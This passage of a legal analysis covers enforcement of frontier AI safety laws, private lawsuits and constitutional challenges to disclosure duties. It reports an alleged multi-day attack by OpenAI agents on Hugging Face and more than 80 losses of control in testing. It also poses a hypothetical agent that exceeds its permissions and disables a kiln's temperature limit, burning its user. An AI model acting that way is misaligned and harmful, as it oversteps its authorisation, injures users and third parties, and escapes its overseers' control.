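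A smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would not owe this penalty. But it might still be liable under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices and allows the state to act on violations of other statutes. The attorney general could probably use that law to seek a court order and up to $2,500 per violation.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
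|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | Attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

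New York's original RAISE Act set fines ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

The maximum state penalties are small compared with a leading developer's revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

| Annual revenue | Revenue per minute | Time to earn $1 million |
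|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the threshold for a large frontier developer) | $951 | 17.5 hours |
| $50 billion (an illustrative AI company) | $95,129 | 10.5 minutes |
| $400 billion (roughly Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2025) | $761,035 | 79 seconds |

The European maximum of 3% equals about 11 days of revenue for all but the smallest of these companies.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the law, while its revenue shows only how easily it could pay. Suppose the company with $50 billion in revenue skips a promised test, releases its model a week early, and raises that week's revenue by 1%, or about $9.6 million. Even if it were sure to be fined $1 million, the violation would still be profitable. Bad publicity and legal costs could make it unprofitable.

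The total penalty also depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 doesn't explain. If a developer fails to publish a required document for 30 days, a court could count that as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as 30, with a maximum of $30 million.

### Enforcement so far

California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The allegations about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes, and about the missing risk tiers had not led to a public decision either. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the European Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2.

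The state's main action is its lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office filed it on November 16, about seven weeks after serving the company with an investigative subpoena. The complaint alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 required OpenAI to report only the incidents that met the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

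*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is seeking monetary damages and an order to stop the risky activities. The complaint's title lists civil penalties rather than damages, along with an injunction and abatement (removal of a continuing danger). Civil penalties go to the government, so they would not compensate the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked.

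The unfair competition and public nuisance laws behind the suit both allow a court to order a company to change its conduct, a remedy that SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention. Penalties for 400 unfair competition violations at $2,500 each would total $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

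States without a frontier AI law can also sue AI developers under existing law. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection statute and common law, the rules judges have developed in earlier cases. It also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. According to Barmann, Florida contends that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

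### Suing directly under the frontier AI laws

A private right of action is a statutory right for private parties to sue over a violation. SB 53 doesn't give the public this right for its disclosure duties, and the New York and Illinois laws also leave enforcement of their disclosure duties to state officials.

Courts sometimes find an implied right to sue in a statute that doesn't mention one, but a plaintiff making that argument would probably fail in all three states. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), a card dealer's suit over shared tips, the California Supreme Court required clear evidence that legislators intended to allow private suits. The text of SB 53 suggests they did not, because it includes detailed rules for employees' retaliation suits and nothing comparable for the public.

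New York courts ask whether a private suit would fit the way legislators chose to enforce a law. Illinois courts imply a right to sue only when a statute would be ineffective in practice without one. A plaintiff in Illinois could argue that a $3 million fine is too small to matter, but a court would probably answer that legislators already provided for fines and annual audits.

### The attorney general clause and section 5(c)

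Under SB 53, the civil penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". But section 5(c) provides that the act's duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". It is unclear how far these clauses allow a private plaintiff to use a violation of SB 53 in a suit under another law.

A developer would argue that legislators let only one official enforce SB 53. On this reading, section 5(c) preserves claims that could succeed without SB 53, such as ordinary fraud claims, but doesn't let a plaintiff enforce SB 53's duties through a different legal claim. The bill's history gives this reading some support, since Winshell reported that its authors had traded away liability provisions.

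A plaintiff would answer that the word "only" applies just to the civil penalty. When SB 53 passed, the Unfair Competition Law already allowed people to sue over violations of other statutes, so it is one of the remedies section 5(c) preserves. Legislators also could have expressly barred such suits in SB 53, as they did in California's consumer privacy act, which says that a violation of it can't serve as the basis for a private suit under another law.

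The California Supreme Court decided two cases in 2013 that help to choose between these readings. In *Rose v. Bank of America*, customers accused a bank of breaking the disclosure rules of a federal savings law. Congress had repealed the private right to sue under that law but left state laws in place, and the court let the customers sue for unfair competition. In *Zhang v. Superior Court*, a property owner named Zhang sued an insurer over its handling of a fire claim. The court said a plaintiff can't use unfair competition law to get around a firm bar on private suits under the state's insurance practices statute. It let Zhang's case continue because she also alleged false advertising, which was unlawful independently of that statute.

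SB 53 looks more like the savings law in *Rose*, because it imposes disclosure duties and expressly preserves other remedies. The plaintiff's reading seems stronger, though no appeals court has settled the question. Even if courts accept it, the plaintiff must still meet every requirement of the older law, because section 5(c) doesn't create a new claim.

### Unfair competition

A 2004 ballot measure limited private lawsuits under the Unfair Competition Law to plaintiffs who lost money or property as a result of the violation. Most people who want developers to follow their safety frameworks have lost neither, so they can't sue under this law.

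The loss that allows a customer to sue can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a company sold locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that allegedly contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court held that customers had lost money if they would not have bought them without the label. By the same reasoning, a hospital that paid for an AI model because its developer promised outside testing could claim a loss if the developer skipped the tests.

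The hospital would need to show that the promise influenced its decision. An email from its purchasing department citing the framework would be good evidence. An ordinary subscriber would have more trouble showing this, since few people read a safety framework before paying for a chatbot. Users of a free version would also have trouble, since they have usually paid nothing.

Even a successful plaintiff can't recover damages under this law. A court can order restitution, which returns money the defendant took from the plaintiff, or issue an injunction. If a developer's agents broke into the systems of a company that had never been its customer, the repair costs might give the company standing to sue. But the developer would have no payment to return, so the company could get an injunction but no money for the repairs.

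A class action could cost a developer more than a state fine. If a million subscribers each recovered $10 because a model was worth less than promised, the developer would owe $10 million, ten times California's maximum fine for one violation. But the subscribers would have to prove they overpaid, and many companies' terms of service require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator.

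### False advertising

California also prohibits sellers from promoting a product with statements they know, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading. A plaintiff would have to identify a specific claim, such as "two outside teams tested this model". A lawsuit over a vague statement such as "we take safety seriously" would probably fail, because a court can't easily test whether the statement is true.

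*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) helps plaintiffs challenge statements that don't look like advertisements. Marc Kasky, an activist, accused Nike of lying in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities about conditions in its overseas factories. The California Supreme Court held that these statements could count as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included customers. A blog post about a new model's safety tests could fit that description. A framework is harder to classify this way, because a developer could say it published the document to obey the law, not to sell anything.

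Kasky didn't claim to have lost any money. The 2004 ballot measure ended private suits of that kind, so a critic who has only read a misleading safety report can no longer bring one.

### Negligence

A plaintiff can bring a negligence claim without having a right to enforce SB 53. The plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to act with reasonable care, and caused an injury through that failure.

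A developer's framework could be valuable evidence in a negligence lawsuit. California juries can consider a company's own safety rules when they decide what reasonable care required, but breaking one doesn't automatically make the company negligent. A framework may also show that the developer had foreseen a danger and knew of a practical way to reduce it.

A developer that followed its framework could cite its compliance as evidence of care. Compliance is not a complete defense, because the developer may have written weak rules and because, under section 5(c), SB 53 doesn't relieve anyone of duties under other law.

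California courts also presume negligence when a defendant has broken a statute, but only if the injury is of the kind the statute was meant to prevent and the plaintiff belongs to the group it was meant to protect. SB 53's framework rules concern catastrophes, so a developer could argue that they were not meant to prevent an injury to one person.

Many plausible AI harms are also purely financial. After the 2015 gas leak at Aliso Canyon near Los Angeles, local businesses sued over sales they lost when residents moved away. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims in 2019 because the businesses had suffered no physical injury or property damage. Shops that lost sales after an AI agent disabled a payment network could face the same objection.

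If a criminal used the model to cause the harm, a developer would also argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. A plaintiff would answer that the developer had created the danger by releasing a model without the safeguards it had promised.

People who say AI models harmed them are already suing. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT urged a user to "let go" on the day he attempted suicide. A framework on catastrophic risk may help little in such a case, since a developer can comply with SB 53 without addressing suicide.

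### Securities fraud

Investors could sue under federal law if a developer misled them about safety and the value of their investment fell when the truth came out. They would have to prove six things:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about an important fact;
- it did so knowingly or recklessly;
- the statement was connected to the purchase or sale of a security;
- the investors relied on the statement;
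- they lost money;
- the deception caused the loss.

Investors in a listed company can often establish reliance on a false statement through a presumption that the share price reflected it. Investors in a private company usually have to show that they relied on the statement themselves. In both cases, the complaint must give specific facts that strongly suggest the company knew or recklessly ignored the truth. Federal law usually pauses the exchange of evidence until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss, so investors may have to find these facts before seeing any internal documents, and the case's survival could depend on a leaked email or a whistleblower's account.

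Investors who sue would also have to show that the safety lapse was important. A skipped test might matter greatly to investors in a company that sells one family of AI models, but much less to investors in Alphabet. The claim would be strongest if a hidden safety failure led to a costly incident.

The potential damages in securities lawsuits are much larger than SB 53's fines. Google found in 2018 that a software flaw had exposed the data of users of Google+, its social network, and didn't promptly tell the public. Shareholders sued its parent company, Alphabet, and a federal appeals court revived much of their case in 2021. Alphabet later agreed to settle for $350 million, which is 350 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. SB 53's exclusion of falling share prices doesn't affect securities law.

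### Standing in federal court

A private plaintiff in federal court must also have suffered a concrete injury. The US Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The case covered 8,185 people whom TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked as possible matches with names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court held that 1,853 of them could sue over that error because TransUnion had sent reports on them to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the label had stayed in TransUnion's files.

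If a developer releases a model without a promised safeguard but no one has been hurt, the situation resembles that of the false labels that stayed in the files. The risk of a future disaster is not enough for a damages claim, though it can sometimes support a request for an injunction, but only if the danger is substantial and imminent. Someone who sues over a missing transparency report would also have to show that its absence caused real harm.

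California state courts don't have to apply the *TransUnion* rule, but a plaintiff suing under the state's unfair competition or false advertising law must still have lost money or property.

### Retaliation suits by employees

SB 53 itself sets out rules for private lawsuits only for retaliation claims. These rules apply to covered employees, whose jobs include managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee must show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. A report is protected if the employee had reasonable cause to make it, even if the company turns out not to have broken the law.

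The act makes the employer's defense difficult. Suppose a researcher tells her manager that the company skipped a promised test, and the company fires her two weeks later. She has to show only that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons.

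A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and must consider whether the firing would make other employees afraid to speak up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. An employee who wins the case can also recover attorney's fees.

Regulatory Oversight describes the relief as limited to injunctions and attorney's fees. SB 53 specifies those remedies, but the full text in AGORA also makes them available in addition to remedies under the state's other laws. The researcher could therefore probably seek lost pay by adding a claim under the general whistleblower statute or for wrongful dismissal.

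Such a suit could publicly reveal a lot about a developer's safety practices, because both sides would have to present evidence about the report and the company's response. But it would compensate the employee, not anyone the model has injured, and the judge couldn't order the company to run the missing test.

### An injured user

Suppose a developer's framework promises that a separate monitoring program will stop any AI agent that exceeds the permissions its user gave it. The developer releases a frontier model without that program. A potter who pays for the model asks an agent to organize the software in her studio. The agent exceeds the permissions she gave it and turns off the temperature limit on her kiln, and she is badly burned.

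She has a fairly good argument that the developer owed her a duty of care, because she was a customer using the product as intended and suffered a physical injury. The terms of service could be a bigger obstacle, because they may send her claim to arbitration. They may also limit the company's liability, although California law restricts contracts that excuse a company from responsibility for breaking the law.

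To prove breach, the plaintiff can argue that releasing the model without the monitor was careless, since the framework shows that the developer considered it necessary. The developer might reply that it had replaced the monitor with something equally good. If the developer had changed its framework before the release, the plaintiff would lose some of her best evidence, though she could still argue that a reasonable company would have kept the monitor.

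To prove causation, she must show that the monitor would probably have prevented the burn. She would have a good case if experts found that it stops 80% of similar actions, but if it stops only 30%, the burn would probably have happened anyway. The experts would need access to the same version of the model and the monitor, and the agent might behave differently each time they repeated the test.

The burn clearly counts as an injury. If the agent had instead caused her a week of lost sales without damaging anything, the rule from the Aliso Canyon case might defeat her claim.

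**Evidence.** The burn may be a reportable incident, because SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes bodily injury. The report would be exempt from public records requests, but the exemption wouldn't prevent her from demanding the company's copy, its activity logs and its test results once she had sued. The developer could ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential, and she would probably have to pay experts to interpret the records.

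She could win, but her claim would be for ordinary negligence, supported by evidence that SB 53 helped create. If the attorney general also fined the developer $1 million for ignoring its framework, none of that money would go to her.

If the agent had stopped before touching the kiln, the developer would still have broken the same promise. But the potter could not sue for negligence without an injury, and only the attorney general could recover SB 53's penalty.

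### Whether to create a private right of action

Supporters of a private right of action can point out that the attorney general alone currently decides whether to seek SB 53's penalty. An attorney general has limited staff and many other priorities, and may drop a case for political reasons or settle it for a small sum. Private suits would continue if the state lost interest. They would also compensate victims and could bring into court internal records that the state never requested.

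California has accepted this reasoning for other AI products. Two weeks after he signed SB 53, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots and lets injured people sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Legislators also passed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots, but Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have let parents sue for damages, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2025).

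A 2025 Senate bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and federal and state attorneys general sue developers, according to Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025).

Chatbot laws are an imperfect comparison because a harmful conversation has an identifiable victim. Nobody in particular is harmed when a developer publishes its framework a month late. If anyone could sue over such a failure, lawyers could search for technical violations and demand settlements, and companies would have another reason to make their promises vague.

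Illinois's biometric privacy law shows how large the sums can become. It allows people to sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation when a company collects fingerprints or face scans without proper consent. In 2023, the state's highest court ruled that each scan of an employee's fingerprint was a separate violation, which the restaurant chain White Castle estimated could cost it more than $17 billion. Legislators amended the law the next year to limit damages to one recovery per person.

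Opponents could also argue that a jury is poorly equipped to judge whether a test for biological weapons knowledge was adequate, and that a trial might expose information useful to an attacker. These are better reasons to restrict who can see the evidence than to bar every suit, since judges already handle trade secrets and classified material.

Legislators could also avoid most of these problems by allowing damages only for people who suffered physical injury or property damage because a developer broke its framework. The potter could then sue, but someone who had merely discovered that a document was late could not. This would do little for deterrence in the cases most central to SB 53, because a disaster that killed thousands of people could produce claims larger than the developer could pay, and a lawsuit afterward would come too late to prevent it.

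California's Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about certain toxic chemicals, lets private parties sue over a missing warning before anyone is hurt. They must give 60 days' notice, can sue only if no public prosecutor has taken up the case, and keep a quarter of any civil penalty. Critics say the law has produced many settlements over minor violations. A similar provision in frontier AI law would probably lead to fewer suits, because that law covers far fewer companies, but most outsiders would lack the records they need to spot a serious breach.

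## Trade secrets, free speech and compelled disclosure

Developers can also sue to stop a state from enforcing a disclosure duty. On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers describe the data they use to train their models. xAI's two main claims are that California is taking its property without compensation by making it reveal trade secrets, and that California is forcing it to speak. AB 2013 doesn't deal with catastrophic risk, but a developer could bring the same claims against almost any disclosure law, including SB 53.

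### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of any size that offer a generative AI system to Californians, including free systems and any released since January 1, 2022. The law exempts systems used only for security, aircraft operation or national defense.

A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its data sets on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a law blog post, lists the summary's twelve topics as given in the court's order. The topics include the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, its purpose, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information.

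AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. California would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 also has no provision that lets developers redact trade secrets.

OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries. xAI also posted one, as a precaution, in a document titled "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is close to SB 53's name for a developer's safety plan. xAI sued because California might decide that the company's short summary wasn't enough.

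### The trade-secret claim

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret is information that its owner tries to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't know it. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that a trade secret can count as property.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that data is much of what distinguishes one AI model from another. Every developer of a legal chatbot might use court websites, for instance, but one of them might also find less obvious sources that improve its answers. If that developer had to name them, its competitors could collect the same data, and no court could make the information secret again. Ordinary customers, xAI says, care how well a model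 works and would gain almost nothing.

xAI makes two arguments that AB 2013 is a taking. The first is that the law appropriates a basic property right, because the right to exclude others is the whole point of a trade secret. When a court finds such an appropriation, the owner wins without any weighing of costs and benefits. The second argument relies on a test that weighs three factors: the economic harm, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action.

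*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a tobacco case, supports xAI's position. A Massachusetts law required cigarette makers to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them. A federal appeals court found that the law, which could destroy valuable trade secrets, was an unconstitutional taking despite its public health purpose.

California replies that AB 2013 asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty, according to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI. If California accepts the two companies' general summaries, xAI would have trouble showing that the law requires it to reveal anything valuable.

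The *Monsanto* decision also partly helps California. The Court found that Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy for data it submitted after the law allowed disclosure, but could for data it submitted earlier under a promise of confidentiality. By that reasoning, xAI has a better claim for Grok-1 and Grok-2, released before Newsom signed AB 2013, than for Grok-4, released ten months afterward.

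Winning the takings claim might not block the law, because the usual remedy for a taking is compensation. xAI argues that an injunction is appropriate because California provides no way to pay that compensation.

### The free-speech claim

The First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak as well as its right to speak. xAI makes the broadest argument in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a drug-pricing case before the Supreme Court. It asks what a state could not demand if it may demand any product information that would interest buyers. Consumers might like to know, for example, how Hermès chooses who can buy a Birkin bag, or how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs.

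Some opponents also object to compelled disclosure on political grounds. In *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, Morgan (2026) calls it "the feckless legislator's favorite tool". He argues that legislators get credit for acting while companies bear costs that voters don't see.

The result of a compelled-speech case depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies:

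| Test | When courts apply it | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | The duty reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Other rules about commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
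| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that compel particular content | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require that warning because the lawyer had little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about his own services.

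In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that test to a California law about centers that counsel pregnant women against abortion. The law required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court found the test didn't fit because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. xAI cites the case as an example of strict scrutiny, but the Court said the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. It also said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

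xAI's closest precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an opinion by Judge Milan Smith for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It concerned AB 587, which required social media companies to report on their content moderation, including whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court held that X Corp., also owned by Musk, would probably win. Those definitions revealed a company's views on divisive political questions, so the court applied strict scrutiny.

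The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends the lenient approach. The institute, which usually argues for stronger speech rights, says that accurate information about commercial products helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that, in another filing, AI researchers argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. For example, undisclosed data can conceal benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on the questions later used to test it.

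These replies explain why the information is useful but don't fully answer xAI's question about limits. The *Zauderer* test sets some limits, since it doesn't cover requirements to disclose opinions or controversial statements, or requirements that are unduly burdensome. It would probably not let a state demand a company's views on its competitors, one of xAI's other examples.

### The rulings so far

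xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have blocked enforcement against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026.

Bernal accepted that details about data sets could hypothetically qualify as trade secrets but found xAI's account too general. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Describing a secret precisely risks revealing it, but courts can seal documents that contain trade secrets.

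Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He rejected the idea that no consumer could use the summaries, but left open whether they would be useful enough. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on its speech claim, though not a likelihood.

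xAI also argued that AB 2013 was too vague, since a developer could not tell whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". Bernal replied that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics. SB 53's list of ten subjects would support a similar answer, despite the act's vagueness about detail.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by November 28. The appeal concerns only the temporary order, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case. Developers therefore still have to comply with AB 2013.

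A 2025 Ninth Circuit decision favors California. The court upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain certain price increases. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, an article in the Ninth Circuit newsletter Part of the Appeal, concludes from the ruling that only political or ideological statements now trigger strict scrutiny in that court. The judges hearing xAI's appeal must normally follow the decision, but its reasoning on trade secrets may be less useful to California. The court held that drug companies could not expect secrecy because they had chosen to enter a highly regulated industry, and AI was not highly regulated when xAI started in 2023.

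The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to overturn the Oregon decision, and xAI filed its brief to support them. On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief against xAI, thinks the courts will probably side with California. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, but a Supreme Court ruling in the Oregon case would. A victory for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other AI laws less, because those claims depend more on the wording of AB 2013.

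### Facts about a model under SB 53

SB 53's transparency report starts with basic details, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Trade secret and compelled speech objections to disclosing these details are weak. A company can't keep the release date of a public product secret, and the information is factual, uncontroversial and useful to customers. The requirement to disclose it would probably survive both *Zauderer* and intermediate scrutiny.

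xAI's broader theory could still cause trouble for this part of the law. The company argues that the lenient tests apply only when a business has already chosen to advertise or sell something, not when it "is not speaking at all". On that view, a state might have to justify even a duty to publish a list of supported languages under strict scrutiny.

### Assessments of catastrophic risk

The framework and the summaries of risk assessments are more open to a free-speech challenge because they mix facts, such as the number of outside teams that tested a model, with judgments. Experts may disagree, for example, with a prediction that the remaining risk of a biological attack is low.

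A developer could therefore compare SB 53 with the law in *X Corp.*, since both require a company to explain how it thinks about a disputed danger, using categories the state chose. California would answer that whether a product could kill people is a safety question, unlike the political question of what counts as hate speech. It could also point out that *NIFLA* did not question the legality of traditional safety warnings.

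xAI's own arguments help California on this point. Its Supreme Court brief concedes that health and safety warnings may fall under *Zauderer*. Its motion against AB 2013 complains that the law doesn't make developers warn the public about dangers, and says that reports from people who test models are more useful than lists of data. SB 53 requires disclosures much closer to the kind xAI said would be useful.

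Developers' freedom to write their own frameworks also helps the state's case, but only to a limited extent. Unlike the notice in *NIFLA*, SB 53 doesn't dictate a message, and a developer that considers catastrophic risk exaggerated can say so in its framework. But AB 587 also let social media companies write their own policies and answer that they had no definition of hate speech, and it still lost in court.

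If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, California could easily show that preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest, but it would have more trouble showing that published summaries directly advance that interest. Evidence about whether disclosure changes developers' conduct could therefore decide the case. Under strict scrutiny, a developer could also argue that confidential reports to the state would protect the public with less compelled speech. A court might then strike down the requirement to publish summaries but keep the duty to follow a safety plan, which regulates conduct rather than speech.

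The trade-secret claim is much weaker here. A developer can redact secrets from its published documents or leave them out of its framework. Sokhansanj describes the redactions as a "safety valve". A developer could raise the claim again if the attorney general challenged a redaction and demanded publication, but it would still have written the document knowing that SB 53 required it to publish. Redactions do little to weaken the free-speech claim, since a developer can't remove a sentence merely because it would prefer not to say it.

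### Confidential reports to the state

The trade-secret objection to incident reports and summaries of internal risk is weaker when only officials read them, because a secret keeps its commercial value if competitors don't see it. A leak or careless sharing between agencies could reduce that value.

Keeping a required disclosure confidential doesn't defeat the free-speech claim. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California children's privacy law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give these assessments to the state on request. The state argued that the First Amendment didn't apply because the assessments were confidential. The court disagreed and kept the requirement blocked.

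Incident reports should be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, since they mainly cover what happened and when, like the reports of workplace accidents or drug side effects that other safety laws require. It is harder to predict how a court would treat the summaries of risk from internal use. They contain judgments and may concern a model that nobody outside the company can buy, so a court might not see them as commercial speech. But the harm in *NetChoice* came from content that children might see, whereas much of what SB 53 covers is conduct, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control.

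SB 53's loophole for developers that never assess their internal models also makes the law easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, because the children's law that the Ninth Circuit blocked required businesses to make assessments. AB 1 would close that loophole, which would bring SB 53 closer to the blocked law.

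## Whether disclosure duties change what companies do

Publishing information about a danger doesn't reduce the danger by itself. The case for disclosure relies on a chain of four steps:

1. A developer publishes accurate information about a risk.
2. Someone who can respond reads the information and understands it.
3. That person's response costs the developer something, such as a lost customer, a lower share price or a stricter law.
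4. The developer changes its conduct to avoid the cost.

Suppose a developer reports that testers got past its model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons in 10% of attempts. A bank about to sign a $20 million contract with the developer sees that a rival developer reports 1%, and buys the rival's model instead. The first developer then spends $5 million on better safeguards.

Any of these steps could fail. The developer might report only that its safeguards are "appropriate", or the two companies might use such different tests that nobody can compare the results. The bank might care only about price. The developer might also switch to an easier test, which would improve the published figure without making the model any safer.

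The third step is especially weak for catastrophic risk, because most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to the bank. A customer who bears little of the risk has little reason to pay more for a safer model.

Developers can use their contracts to make their disclosures harder to check, since readers often can't verify a claim without testing the model. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on how developers disclose changes to released models, describes companies that publish a lot about their models while restricting outside evaluation. Cohere's terms of service, for example, restrict benchmarking.

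A company that expects criticism may also fix a problem before it publishes anything. Supporters of disclosure can fairly count this as an effect, but outsiders would rarely see it.

### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from mining. In 2010, a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, Congress required mine owners that report to the US securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published those records, so *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could measure the effect of showing investors information that was already public.

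The study compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. In the first group, safety citations fell by 11%, injuries by 13%, and labor productivity by about 0.9% relative to the second. The drop in productivity suggests that companies changed how they worked, not just their paperwork. Share prices and mutual funds' holdings gave some evidence that investors had become more aware of safety. The comparison can't fully rule out the possibility that owners that answer to investors also faced more public pressure after the disaster.

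Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard example of a successful disclosure requirement. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade of A, B or C. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the last result using more hospital data and adding illnesses that doctors must report to the state. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so hospitalizations there would probably have fallen anyway. The original method also detected the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, none of which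 had changed their grading. This leaves little reason to believe the 20% figure. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but better inspection scores don't show that fewer people got sick.

Hospital report cards show that disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for coronary bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. It found that surgeons had shifted toward healthier patients, who were less likely to die and raise the surgeons' published death rates. Costs rose and sicker patients did worse. The paper concluded that the report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run.

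Other research on the New York report cards is more favorable. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) found that hospitals with high reported death rates lost patients and later improved. Both findings can be true, because a hospital can improve its care and also avoid difficult cases. An AI developer could similarly choose tests its model is likely to pass.

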